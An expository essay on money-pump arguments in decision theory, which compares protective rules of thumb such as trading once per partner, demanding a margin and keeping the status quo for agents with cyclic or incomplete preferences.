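# Simple decision rules as protection against money pumps

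## Money pumps and what it means to resist one

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to an agent when it is offered, that together leave the agent worse off than if it had not traded. Decision theorists have used the idea since the 1950s, mainly in arguments about rationality. Some patterns of preference let a stranger take an agent's money and give nothing back, and many philosophers and economists have inferred that those patterns are irrational. The pattern they discuss most is cyclic preferences, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

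Less attention goes to the more practical question of how an agent can protect itself if it keeps its inconsistent preferences, either because repairing them is too laborious or because it likes them as they are. It might still avoid losing money by following a rule of thumb, such as never dealing twice with the same partner. Such rules differ a good deal in how they work, what the agent gives up by following them, which pumps they stop, and how easily someone who knows the rule can profit from it.

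### The three-trade pump

Ordinary tastes can produce cyclic preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those cases prefers the cup with less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

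Suppose an exploiter charges the drinker one cent per swap. An exploiter is anyone who profits from an agent's inconsistency without knowing more about the goods than the agent does. The drinker starts with the one-lump cup.

| Swap | Gives up | Receives | Reason for accepting | Paid so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | one lump | three lumps | noticeably sweeter | 1 cent |
| 2 | three lumps | two lumps | tastes the same, less sugar | 2 cents |
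| 3 | two lumps | one lump | tastes the same, less sugar | 3 cents |

The drinker now holds the original cup and is three cents poorer, despite having preferred the result of each swap, even after paying the fee. The exploiter can repeat the cycle, and if the drinker's preferences don't change, $10 will last 333 rounds.

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, illustrated the money pump with a choice of jobs, an example they said was inspired by Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their Mr. S. can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He values one step up in rank more than $500, but values $1,000 more than two steps. The department head lets him move from assistant to associate professor for $25, then to full professor for another $25, and then offers him the assistant professorship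 again, which he prefers to the full professorship. Even without the payments, Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three jobs, because a rational choice, as they define it, is an option to which the chooser prefers no other, and he prefers another job to each one.

### Assumptions behind the pump

A money pump works only if the agent is willing to pay something to swap. If the drinker preferred three lumps to one but would not pay even a cent for the change, the swaps would bring the drinker back to the start with no money lost. Gustafsson rules this out with the principle that whenever an agent strictly prefers X to Y, there is some slightly worse version of X, identical except for a small certain loss, that it still prefers to Y. This is a weak requirement, since a fee on just one of the three swaps is enough to leave the drinker poorer.

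The exploiter must also have no private information. A dealer who knows that a car has a cracked engine block can profit from a buyer whose preferences are perfectly orderly. Gustafsson excludes such cases because losing to someone who knows more is not necessarily a sign of irrationality.

Then there is the way the agent chooses. The coffee drinker takes each offer as though no other would ever follow, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. (An agent that foresees the whole series can escape this particular pump, though not every pump that Gustafsson builds.)

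A money pump also requires that past trades not influence what the agent wants now, an assumption listed in *A confusion about preference orderings*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong. A drinker who has paid twice might regard one lump after those trades as a different and worse outcome than one lump without them, and refuse the last swap. Gustafsson replies that if any difference in history could make an outcome different, no sequence of choices would count as a violation of anything.

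Davidson and colleagues addressed a related worry, that someone might prefer x to y and y to z at one time and, with good reason, z to x later. They treat x at the earlier time and x at the later time as separate alternatives, which removes the cycle. They also find it more plausible to treat a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period and single choices as evidence of it. So a person who changes their mind between payments does not have cyclic preferences, and has bought something they wanted each time.

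An agent can start to resist a money pump by violating one of these assumptions. An agent that demands a large margin before it trades violates the assumption about small payments, and one that checks its records before answering an offer no longer judges offers one at a time.

### Strong and weak pumps

After three swaps, the coffee drinker is back where they started, but with less money. Other pumps involve chance, and the agent can't return to its position before the chance event. Armstrong (2009), in the LessWrong post *Money pumping*, therefore distinguishes strong pumps from weak ones. A strong pump returns the agent to its starting position without any lottery being resolved along the way, so the exploiter can repeat it immediately until the agent runs out of money or changes its preferences. A weak pump leaves the agent where it would have been without trading, but only after a chance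 event has been resolved, so the exploiter must wait for a new set-up before collecting again.

One example of the weak kind starts with a pair of choices that Maurice Allais made famous in 1953. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Allais Paradox*, adjusts the figures to simplify the arithmetic. The first choice is between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. The second is between a 34% chance of $24,000 and a 33% chance of $27,000. When experimenters put both choices to the same people, most take the certain $24,000 in the first and the 33% chance of $27,000 in the second.

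No assignment of utilities fits that pair of answers. Set the utility of winning nothing at zero and write u for the utility of a sum of money. Taking the certain $24,000 means that

u($24,000) > 33/34 × u($27,000),

and multiplying both sides by 0.34 gives

0.34 × u($24,000) > 0.33 × u($27,000).

Taking the 33% chance in the second choice implies the reverse. The contradiction appears for any function u, however quickly extra money loses its value for the chooser.

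Yudkowsky turns the conflict into a pump with a die and a switch. At noon the exploiter rolls a hundred-sided die, and any number above 34 ends the game without a prize. Otherwise, at five past twelve, the agent gets $24,000 if the switch is on A, or a 33/34 chance of $27,000 if it is on B. The switch starts on A. Before noon the agent prefers a 33% chance of $27,000 to a 34% chance of $24,000, so it pays a cent to move the switch to B. The die comes up 12. The agent now prefers a certain $24,000 to the gamble, so it pays a second cent to move the switch back to A.

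The agent has spent two cents, and the switch is back where it started. Had the die shown 80, the agent would have spent one cent on a switch that no longer controlled anything. Whatever the die shows, the agent ends up one or two cents poorer than if it had left the switch alone. This is a sure loss, meaning that the agent ends with something certainly worse than an outcome it could have had.

Armstrong ties each kind of pump to an axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account on which a rational agent ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of their outcomes' utilities. Two of the axioms matter here. Transitivity requires that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that if an agent likes A at least as much as B, then for any C and any probability p, it likes the gamble "A with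 probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

A strong pump is a chain of acceptable swaps that returns an agent to its starting point with at least one strict improvement on the way. Armstrong proves that an agent whose preferences are complete (it can compare any two options) and continuous (a technical condition) is immune to strong pumps if and only if those preferences are transitive. Transitivity gives immunity because transitive preferences cannot contain such a chain.

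An agent with transitive preferences is vulnerable to weak pumps exactly when it violates independence. If it violates independence, then for some prospects A, B, C and D, it prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and D at the same odds, even though it likes B at least as much as A and D at least as much as C. Suppose it holds the mixture of B and D. Before the draw, the exploiter sells it a binding contract to replace B with A or D with C, depending on the draw. After the draw, the exploiter offers to undo the exchange, and the agent agrees. It ends up with what it would have had anyway, minus the price of the contract. In Yudkowsky's example, A is the gamble on $27,000, B is the certain $24,000, and C and D are both nothing. An agent that satisfies independence is safe because any mixture it prefers to its current one must be better in at least one branch, and if the draw falls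 on that branch, no series of trades it would accept leads back.

Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, pointed out a gap in this proof in the comments under Armstrong's post. The second sale succeeds only if the agent ranks A and B the same way after the draw as before. An agent could like B at least as much as A before the draw and prefer A afterwards. The agent would then still want what the contract had given it, and would keep it. Dai added that preferences that violate independence have to change in this way as events unfold for the agent to avoid inconsistency over time.

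Economists had already given a similar answer. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that for such an agent, a risk it has borne without harm has been consumed but is still relevant. On this view, an agent that has survived the noon die roll still takes the 66% chance of nothing into account at 12:05 and leaves the switch on B.

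Dai's objection is sound because Armstrong's result about weak pumps needs the further premise that a chance event leaves the agent's ranking of the remaining options unchanged, and an agent can violate independence without satisfying that premise. The objection does not help an agent that would pay to move the switch back, as Yudkowsky says his would. Armstrong acknowledges in a closing note that an agent may look ahead and behave as if it followed independence.

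The result about strong pumps has a smaller loophole. One commenter quoted the decision theorist Peter Fishburn, who observed in 1988 that a person with cyclic preferences over three options may still have a favourite among the lotteries over those options. Anyone who starts with that lottery, or trades for it, can stop there. Armstrong answered that he could still pump a person with cyclic preferences if he were the only trader and offered only the three pure options. He conceded that these conditions were restrictive, and that if people generally escape being pumped, something more than their simple preferences must explain it.

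Not every such payment is a money pump. If uncertainty makes the agent nervous, the fee may buy relief, much as an insurance premium does. Armstrong accepts this as one legitimate model of the situation. He also claims, without giving data, that most people feel they are buying a service at the time but feel pumped afterwards, especially if the trades recur. Another commenter suggested that fund managers run weak pumps on clients who would have done as well alone. Someone replied that such managers profit from their clients' ignorance, whereas a money pump exploits people's preferences.

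### Rules of thumb for limited agents

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by an agent's degrees of belief, that together guarantee the agent a net loss however events turn out. By the Dutch book theorem, such a set exists whenever the odds at which the agent will bet violate the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the agent can always prevent the loss by refusing to bet.

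An agent that refuses every trade can't be money-pumped, but it also misses every trade that would benefit it. Useful protection therefore requires the agent to accept some of the offers it prefers and refuse others.

Making the preferences consistent would be the thorough remedy, but a real agent may not be able to do the work it takes. Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this limitation. The agent of economic theory has complete information about its options, foresees their consequences perfectly, and can solve the resulting optimisation problem. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this ideal with the kind of rational behaviour that is possible with the information and computing capacity organisms actually have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes a related difficulty that Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of subjective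 probability, raised against his own subject. To comply fully with the theory, someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

Keeping preferences consistent is similarly demanding. An agent with 100 goods to rank faces 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples that could contain a three-step cycle, not counting gambles. If it finds a cycle, it must also decide which of the preferences to give up.

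A rule of thumb can take much less effort, and people may already rely on one. *Real-world examples of money-pumping*, a discussion on LessWrong, quotes Nick Beckstead's dissertation on why nobody hears of people who fall victim to money pumps. Perhaps nobody offers them the right trades, but Beckstead thinks it more plausible that people do not act on their preferences as inflexibly as the argument requires. This conjecture fits the idea of a rule of thumb that protects an agent from exploitation by blocking some trades the agent would otherwise prefer to make.

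### Four tests for a protective rule

Suppose the coffee drinker keeps the cyclic tastes but adopts a toy rule of at most one trade a day.

A rule can be tested by asking whether an exploiter who knows both the rule and the agent's preferences can still cause a sure loss, leaving the agent with something certainly worse than it could have had, and how much the agent can lose in total. A limit of one trade a day slows the three-swap pump without stopping it. A full circuit takes three days, and the drinker loses $3.65 a year for as long as the tastes and the exploiter last. The same rule does better against the die and the switch, because an agent that has paid one cent before noon cannot pay another at five past twelve and so keeps the gamble it wanted in the morning. A rule may therefore stop a weak pump but only delay a strong one, and a cap on the total loss is worth more than a lower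 rate of loss.

An agent that refused every trade would pass that test, so a rule should also be judged by its forgone gains, the beneficial trades it makes the agent refuse. Identifying these takes some care when preferences are cyclic, because every step around the cycle looks like a gain to the agent. The clear cases are offers of the same thing with a bonus. If the drinker has already used the day's trade and is then offered an identical cup plus ten cents, the rule costs the drinker ten cents.

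The third test is whether the result depends on the order of offers. Under a limit of one trade a day, it does. Suppose the drinker gets two offers in a day, one worth a cent and the other worth a dollar. If the one-cent offer comes first, the drinker takes it and misses the dollar they would have gained in the opposite order. Whoever controls the order has some control over what the agent ends up with.

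That control allows meta-level arbitrage, which means profiting from the protective rule itself rather than from the preferences behind it. Suppose the drinker has a standing arrangement to buy coffee from a café at $3 a cup, and a rival will offer the same coffee for $2 this afternoon. Switching cafés counts as a trade. The first café can offer a trifling improvement in the morning, which uses up the day's trade, and keep its customer at $3. This would work equally well on a customer with perfectly consistent preferences who followed the same rule, which distinguishes meta-level arbitrage from an ordinary money pump. It needs no separate test, because the harm it does already counts as a sure loss or a forgone gain, in this case the dollar a cup that the customer could have saved.

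The fourth test is how much memory and computation the rule requires. A limit of one trade a day requires the drinker to remember only whether today's trade has happened. Other rules require a list of past partners, a record of everything the agent has given up, or a forecast of every offer still to come. The more limited the agent is, the more these requirements count against a rule. If they are large enough, following the rule takes as much work as putting the preferences in order.

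## Refusing to deal again with the same partner

Someone who feels cheated by a shop usually stops going there. To turn this habit into a protective rule, an agent needs a list of partners to avoid, an event that adds a partner to the list, and a length of time for the partner to stay on it. The agent refuses every offer from a partner on the list, however attractive the swap, and otherwise follows its preferences as usual.

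An agent with such a list responds differently to the same offer depending on its past. Gustafsson rules this out with a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point. In a LessWrong question, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, the poster objects that this amounts to assuming agents without memory. The poster imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, and who refuses to trade with anyone they know to be running a pump. The diner accepts that this sometimes means keeping a topping they like less than the one on offer. One person replied that adding memory isn't very interesting, because it doesn't settle whether to model the diner as having a preference ordering at all. That is a fair point about theories of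 rationality, but an agent that only wants to keep its money doesn't need to settle that question.

### Three versions of the rule

An agent can trade only once with each partner, keep trading with a partner until it notices a loss, or refuse to trade at all. The three policies compare as follows for the coffee drinker who pays a cent per swap.

| | One trade per partner | Refusal after a loss | No trade |
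| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the drinker records | every past partner's name | what they held and paid with each partner | nothing |
| What triggers refusal | the first completed trade | getting an old cup back with less money | any offer |
| What a lone exploiter can take | 1 cent | 3 cents | nothing |
| What three exploiters can take by selling one swap each, over and over | 3 cents | no limit | nothing |
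| Good trades the drinker misses | all repeat trades | trades with partners wrongly blamed | all |

Allowing one trade per partner works well against a lone exploiter. The drinker pays a cent to exchange one lump for three and never deals with that exploiter again. Even after paying, the drinker has a cup they prefer to the original, and so avoids a sure loss. The rule also stops the pump with the die and the switch, provided nobody else makes the second sale.

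Refusing after a loss is probably closer to what people do, but it doesn't prevent the first loss. The drinker pays three cents before getting the original cup back, and six if it takes two rounds to notice. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, mentions the philosopher Frederick Schick's 1986 proposal that a person might stop before completing the cycle. After paying $25 twice, Mr. S. is a full professor, and he may "get the drift" and refuse to go on. He is $50 poorer but has a job he prefers to the one he just gave up. One more trade would leave him $75 poorer and an assistant professor again.

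To stop in time, Mr. S. must recognise the cycle before it closes and then refuse an offer that he still prefers. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, points out that Schick takes for granted that discovering the inconsistency in his past choices will move Mr. S. to stop. A fixed rule about partners requires less of Mr. S., since he only has to check a name.

The length of the ban matters too. If the drinker clears the list every January, an exploiter limited to one trade before being banned can come back for another cent each year. A permanent ban prevents this, but the list keeps growing.

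An agent that refuses to trade with anyone doesn't need a list of past partners, and Gustafsson uses refusing all of an exploiter's offers as a benchmark for exploitation. But refusing every trade saves the agent at most one fee per partner compared with allowing each partner one trade.

### Sharing the work among several exploiters

A commenter under *Money pumping* predicted that someone would defend inconsistent preferences by saying, "I'd catch on after a round or two", but thought this defence failed because the agent could face more than one exploiter. Once others learn that the agent is vulnerable, a group could keep taking its money through trades over several years. Another participant believed that strong pumps hardly ever work on individuals, because people catch on quickly, but that they might survive in institutions as regulatory loopholes.

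The reply about several exploiters is correct. Suppose 300 partners each sell the drinker one swap for one cent. Three swaps make a cycle, so the drinker goes round 100 times and pays $3. No partner trades twice, so the rule never blocks a swap. If the partners spread their offers over ten years, the drinker gets one about every twelve days and loses 30 cents a year, which is easy to overlook.

But $3 is also the most that these partners can take. Trading only once with each partner limits the agent's total loss to the number of partners multiplied by the largest fee the agent would pay. That limit is very low for a coffee drinker in a small town, but Mr. S. would lose $7,500 to 300 department heads at $25 each.

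Refusing to deal with a partner after a loss sets no such limit. Three exploiters can get around the rule if each always sells the same swap: the first from one lump to three, the second from three to two, and the third from two to one. The drinker is glad to get every cup, and no partner ever gives back a cup that the drinker traded to them. The drinker therefore has no reason to ban anyone, and the cycle can run until their money is gone.

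The drinker could keep one account for all partners, which is a different rule because it watches for losses from any source. They would then notice the loss, but they still wouldn't know whom to ban. If two exploiters make the first two swaps and an honest café makes the third at its normal price, the café hands back the original cup. A drinker who blames the latest partner will stop going to the café and keep trading with the exploiters.

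Something like this division of roles can arise without any plan. A contributor to *Real-world examples of money-pumping* described an acquaintance who would buy a new games console, realise he could no longer pay his rent, and sell the console for much less than it had cost. A few months later he would do it again. His friends were happy to buy things from him cheaply. Others in the discussion blamed bad budgeting or extreme impatience, and they may well be right that it isn't a money pump. Still, refusing to deal again with the same partner would not have helped him much, because the shops only sold to him and his friends only bought from him.

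Someone else in the same discussion argued that finding a cycle in another person's preferences takes effort, and that a pump that runs only a few times before the victim notices may not earn enough to justify the effort. Allowing one trade per partner makes this worse for the exploiter, who then earns only one fee. A group of exploiters can get around this if one member does the research and tells the rest. With one-cent swaps, the research would have to cost the whole group less than $3, so the pump is hardly worth organising, though it might be with Mr. S.

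### When a new name costs nothing

So far, the drinker has always known whether they have met a partner before. Online, a partner may be able to change names for free. One exploiter with 300 accounts could then collect all 300 cents, and open more accounts to collect more, so the limit of one fee per partner would protect the drinker very little.

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied how well people can cooperate when they can shed a bad reputation this way. One of their examples is a woman who claimed to have an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the members found out she was lying and chased her away, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another group.

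In the model, players meet in random pairs each round. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets −1. After each round, a share α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the history of any name.

With permanent names, a one-round punishment is enough to deter defection. Everyone cooperates, except against a player who broke this rule in the previous round. A defector gains 1 now but gets −1 instead of 1 in the next round if they are still playing, which has probability 1 − α. The expected loss is therefore 2(1 − α), which exceeds the gain when α is below one half. If names can be replaced for free, the defector can return as a newcomer and escape the punishment.

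Players can recover most of the cooperation if newcomers cooperate with veterans but veterans sometimes defect against newcomers, which makes an old name with a clean record worth keeping. Suppose a tenth of the players leave each round (α = 0.1), the population is large and mistakes are negligible. By Friedman and Resnick's formulas, veterans then have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers, and the average payoff is 1 − α/(2 − α), or about 0.95 instead of 1.

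Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than this when α is below 0.3, the population is large and players make occasional mistakes. In a large population, someone makes a mistake in almost every round, and nobody can tell an offender who has changed names from a real newcomer. Honest newcomers are therefore distrusted too, and they lose out as a result.

A money pump is harder to police than defection. Defection hurts the other player at once and goes on the public record, but the drinker in a money pump wanted every swap, so anyone who looks up the exploiter will find satisfied customers. A drinker who allows one trade per partner must also find a new partner for every trade. Where people can change names freely and there is no public record, this drinker trades only with strangers, the people Friedman and Resnick's players have most reason to distrust.

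The drinker could charge each new partner two cents before the first trade. An exploiter would then pay $6 for 300 names that bring in $3. But an honest café that makes less than two cents on a cup would stay away too. Friedman and Resnick found a similar drawback in entry fees for a whole community. In their example, a fee matters only a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to the others. A fee high enough to keep the wealthy from cheating is more than the poorer players would gain by joining.

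Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once in a given community. An intermediary checks who the applicant is and then certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. They compare this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that contains a letter and a sheet of carbon paper, which copies the signature onto the letter. If the drinker trades only with people who hold such a certificate, a lone exploiter can again take only one cent, but three hundred exploiters can still each get a certificate and take one cent.

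### Damage done in a single transaction

A rule against repeat trades can't block a first trade, so a partner might try to run the whole money pump in one deal. Suppose a café offers the drinker a contract with three clauses, each of which exchanges one cup for the next in the cycle and costs a cent. A drinker who approves the contract clause by clause will sign it and lose three cents to a stranger, but one who considers it as a whole will refuse, because it charges three cents for the cup they already have.

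Armstrong suggested a less obvious package in the discussion under *Money pumping*. If an agent overestimates the chance that an exchange will go wrong, he could sell it insurance for a hundred trades in one transaction. The agent would be happy to buy, and a ban on repeat trades would come too late. Armstrong acknowledged that profiting from a mistaken belief isn't technically a money pump. (Gustafsson also has a pump that needs only one accepted trade, but its victim has to be an agent that plans ahead.)

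Philosophers use "synchronic money pump" to mean something more abstract. As Levy explains, Gustafsson proposed it in 2013 to answer people who say that an agent could just refuse to trade. Mr. S. now makes a single choice among all three jobs, and nobody offers him swaps or asks for money. Whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Gustafsson concluded that the exploiter was only a vivid illustration, and that refusing to deal with one doesn't fix the real fault in the preferences.

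The philosopher David Lewis had made a similar point about Dutch books, in a passage that Levy quotes. Lewis granted that there are few crooked bookmakers and that you can refuse to do business with one if you spot him in time. But he objected that an agent who is vulnerable to a Dutch book has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction, whether or not anyone exploits this.

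Levy thinks the two old objections, that exploiters are rare and that they are easy to avoid, also apply to the single choice. Gustafsson's argument works only if Mr. S.'s preferences between pairs of jobs carry over to a choice among three, and such preferences don't always carry over. Levy borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome, in which Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying at home, and staying at home to Rome. He would feel cowardly staying at home when he could be in the mountains, but choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured. If he has all three options, he can go to Rome and be content. Levy says preferences very commonly depend on context in this way, so the trap Gustafsson describes is rare. An agent that does face it can avoid it by choosing in some other way, for instance at random.

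Maurice's preferences are arguably not cyclic, because staying at home instead of climbing is a different option from staying at home instead of seeing Rome. Levy follows Broome in accepting that there must be a limit to distinguishing options in this way. He therefore considers a person who has no good reason to distinguish the two versions of an option C, and whose preferences over A, B and C are cyclic. He argues that even this person may regard C differently when A and B are both available, and so may be content with A. His argument fails if preference is defined so that choosing one option over another in any situation commits you to never choosing the other when both are available. Some decision theorists do define it this way, but Levy thinks cases like Maurice's make the definition implausible.

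Piper objects to the synchronic pump for a different reason. If a person's choices determine their preferences, then the job Mr. S. takes is the one he most prefers, and a single choice can't reveal a cycle. For his preferences to be cyclic, he must have made other choices earlier, so the pump depends on those choices too. Her objection depends on this view of preference. If a preference is instead a disposition to rank options a certain way when comparing them, as Gustafsson assumes in *Money-Pump Arguments*, Mr. S. can have all three preferences at the moment he chooses.

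Levy's reply seems stronger, because it doesn't require preferences to consist of past choices. In any case, the dispute is about whether cyclic preferences are irrational. Mr. S. loses no money in the synchronic pump, so it gives him no reason to think a rule about partners has failed.

The drinker could lose money in a single choice if he picked at random and one option was the same as another but with a fee attached. *Money-Pump Arguments* prevents this with a rule that excludes an option if something else on the menu is better than it and better than everything it beats. Suppose the drinker can choose a cup with one, two or three lumps, or the one-lump cup for an extra cent. The rule excludes only the one-lump cup with the fee, because the same cup without the fee beats it and also beats the two-lump cup, the only option it beats. But the rule doesn't help if the drinker applies it to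 each swap separately. By the third swap, the one-lump cup without the fee is no longer on offer, so the rule lets him pay the extra cent. An agent with cyclic preferences is therefore safer making one large choice than a series of small ones.

### What the rule costs

A drinker who never visits the same café twice gives up some protection against ordinary bad service. Friedman and Resnick observe that people behave well in repeated dealings to avoid later consequences. If the café's owner knows that the drinker won't be back, the owner has less reason to make a good cup. A drinker who refuses to return only after a loss preserves this incentive, since a café that behaves well keeps its customer.

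Someone who knows the rule can also profit from it. Suppose a town has two cafés that charge $3 a cup, and a coffee drinker who follows the rule would pay up to $5. After the drinker buys once from the first café, only the second is left, and its owner can charge $4.99. The drinker then pays an extra $1.99 for that cup, a loss to meta-level arbitrage.

The largest cost is usually the forgone gains from honest partners. The following calculation is the author's own, and its figures are invented. Of the partners who offer a second trade, let a share q be exploiters who take f per trade, and let the rest give the agent a gain of g. On average, accepting a second trade is worth

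(1 − q) × g − q × f,

so refusing pays only if q × f is greater than (1 − q) × g, or equivalently if q is greater than g/(f + g). If an exploiter takes one cent and an honest trade brings two, refusing pays only when more than two thirds of these partners are exploiters. If only a tenth of them are, then out of 300 repeat offers the drinker avoids 30 cents in fees and misses $5.40 in gains. The balance changes if exploiters take more. When the fee is ten times the typical gain, refusing pays as soon as exploiters exceed one in eleven.

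Whether to refuse depends on the share of repeat offers that come from exploiters, who may be more persistent than other people. If one partner in ten is an exploiter, but exploiters come back twenty times as often as honest partners, they make about 69% of the repeat offers. That is just enough to justify refusing when f is one cent and g is two cents.

Nobody in these debates has measured q. *Real-world examples of money-pumping* reports several months of looking for a convincing case without finding one, which suggests that exploiters are rare and that refusing all repeat trades costs far more than it saves. This evidence is weak, though, because people may already stop dealing with partners who cost them money, which would also make pumps hard to find.

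When honest partners come back often, refusing to deal with a partner only after a loss is much cheaper than banning everyone after one trade. Suppose an honest café would offer the drinker 50 more trades worth two cents each, while an exploiter could take only two more cents before the cycle closed and the drinker noticed. Banning everyone would then be better only if more than 98% of partners were exploiters. This assumes that each exploiter works alone. If three of them split the cycle, the drinker can never attribute a loss to any one of them, so the losses can continue indefinitely.

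## Trading only for a clear gain

Under a margin rule, an agent accepts an exchange only if the new item, after any fee, is better than the old one by at least a set amount. The rule applies equally to strangers and regular partners, so the agent doesn't need to keep a list of names. However, it does need to know how much better one item is than another, and a ranking gives only their order.

Suppose an agent has cyclic preferences over A, B and C and would pay up to $5 for each step of the cycle. If the agent demands no margin, an exploiter can take $15 per cycle. If it demands a margin of $2, the exploiter can charge only $3 a swap, or $9 per cycle. This calculation and the others about this agent are the author's own and use invented figures. Each extra dollar of margin saves the agent $3 per cycle, but its total loss can still grow without limit unless the margin reaches $5, the full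 strength of the preferences.

### How large the margin has to be

The preferences in a cycle can differ in strength. Suppose an agent would pay $5 to replace A with C, $8 to replace C with B, and only $2 to replace B with A. With a margin of $3, it refuses the last swap even for free, so an exploiter who only charges fees can't complete the cycle.

An exploiter who is willing to pay out can. Armstrong points out in *Money pumping* that he can add a trinket to a swap that leaves the agent indifferent, and get the trinket back later. The same trick works here. The exploiter charges $2 for the first swap and $5 for the second, then pays the agent $1 to take A back, and keeps $6. For a cycle of n steps worth v₁ to vₙ, with a margin of m, the exploiter's takings per cycle are

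v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ − n × m.

This falls to zero only when the margin reaches the average step, which is $5 in this example, although the weakest preference is worth $2.

Even an exploiter who never pays out can profit once. After two swaps the agent has spent $7 and holds B, which it likes less than the A it started with, so it has made a sure loss. The margin makes this loss harder to repair. If an honest partner offered to exchange B for A at no charge, the agent would refuse, because the improvement is worth only $2.

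A high margin also makes the agent refuse every honest trade worth less than the margin. Suppose the exploiter can run the earlier cycle of three $5 steps ten times a year, and the agent also gets 100 honest offers a year, with gains spread evenly between $0 and $10.

| Margin | Lost to the exploiter | Forgone honest gains | Total cost per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $150 | $0 | $150 |
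| $2 | $90 | $20 | $110 |
| $3 | $60 | $45 | $105 |
| $5 | $0 | $125 | $125 |

On these figures, a $3 margin costs the agent least, even though it allows some exploitation. Stopping the pump completely costs least only if the exploiter can run at least 17 cycles a year. The table assumes that honest partners never change their terms. But a seller who can afford to lower the price might do so to meet the margin, and the rule would then help the agent bargain.

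Sellers can profit from the rule when the agent is already their customer. A coffee drinker who judges each cup separately and switches only for a gain of at least $2 won't leave a café that charges $3 for one that sells the same coffee at $1.50. The first café can use this meta-level arbitrage to charge almost $2 more than its rival and keep the customer.

The order of offers still matters, but less than under a limit of one trade a day. An agent with consistent preferences that accepts an improvement worth $2 will then refuse an item worth $3.50 more than its original one, because the further gain is only $1.50. But whatever the order, it ends up less than one margin short of the best item it was offered.

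The agent needs a margin larger than at least one of its two preferences to avoid the money pump with the die and the switch. If the margin blocks only the second payment, the agent pays once and keeps the gamble it wanted that morning. But someone might well prefer a certain $24,000 to the gamble by several hundred dollars, and a margin that large would rule out most everyday purchases.

### Keeping what one has when options are hard to compare

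An agent that trades only when a new item is better by some margin keeps what it has if it can't say how much better the new item is, or whether it is better at all. The economist Michael Mandler calls this limiting case status quo maintenance, and defends it for agents with incomplete preferences, meaning agents that cannot rank some pairs of options.

Being unable to rank two things differs from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between an apple and an orange will take the apple if a cent is added to it, but someone who can't rank them may still be unable to after the cent is added. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this inability a preferential gap and distinguishes it from indifference by its insensitivity to small improvements and losses.

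Suppose a castaway thinks a fish is worth somewhere between one banana and four, and can't be more exact. Selling a fish for two bananas then seems neither better nor worse than not trading, and the same is true of buying a fish for three. A castaway who makes both swaps ends up with the same number of fish and one banana fewer. Under status quo maintenance, the castaway refuses both swaps, selling a fish only for four bananas or more and buying one only for a single banana or less.

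Mandler (2025), in the introduction to *Economics without Preferences*, gives the general form of the money pump. A bundle z contains slightly more of two goods than a bundle w, and the agent can't rank either of them against a third bundle, x. If it swaps unranked bundles freely, it can go from z to x and then from x to w, ending up with less of both goods. Refusing the first swap prevents this. An agent can arrive at such refusals by using several rankings that all seem reasonable and swapping only when the new bundle is better on every one, so that in practice the decision depends on the ranking least favorable to the swap.

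The castaway's selling price is far above the buying price. Behavioural economists have found the same gap in people and usually attribute it to loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more sharply than gains. They often model it by letting a person's preferences change with what the person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this turns one person into several agents, so nobody can judge whether a decision made that person better off. Unchanging but incomplete preferences explain the behaviour without that difficulty. *Choices without preferences*, published in *Psychological Review* in 2025, also separates evaluating options from acting on the evaluation, and argues that the caution enters when people act. If that is right, people who cling to what they own are following something like a protective rule and need not dislike losing unusually strongly.

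The rule makes choices look inconsistent. The castaway won't trade the fish for the bananas or the bananas for the fish, so an economist who infers preferences from choices will find a violation of transitivity. Mandler replies that the castaway's choices between unranked bundles don't express preferences, and that this pattern of choice protects the castaway from a harmful series of trades.

But as Mandler says, the protection requires the agent's actual preferences to be transitive. The coffee drinker can rank every pair of cups and strictly prefers the cup offered in each swap. Status quo maintenance therefore doesn't block any of the swaps, and the drinker still loses three cents.

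The drinker would be safer if one of the preferences in the cycle were missing. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, the philosopher Toby Handfield suggests something similar about value in general. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have argued that "better than" isn't transitive, and Handfield answers that rational agents might instead regard some of the options as incommensurate and reasonably stick with the status quo among them. This would help a drinker who really couldn't compare one lump with two, but the drinker in the example prefers the cup with less sugar when two cups taste the same.

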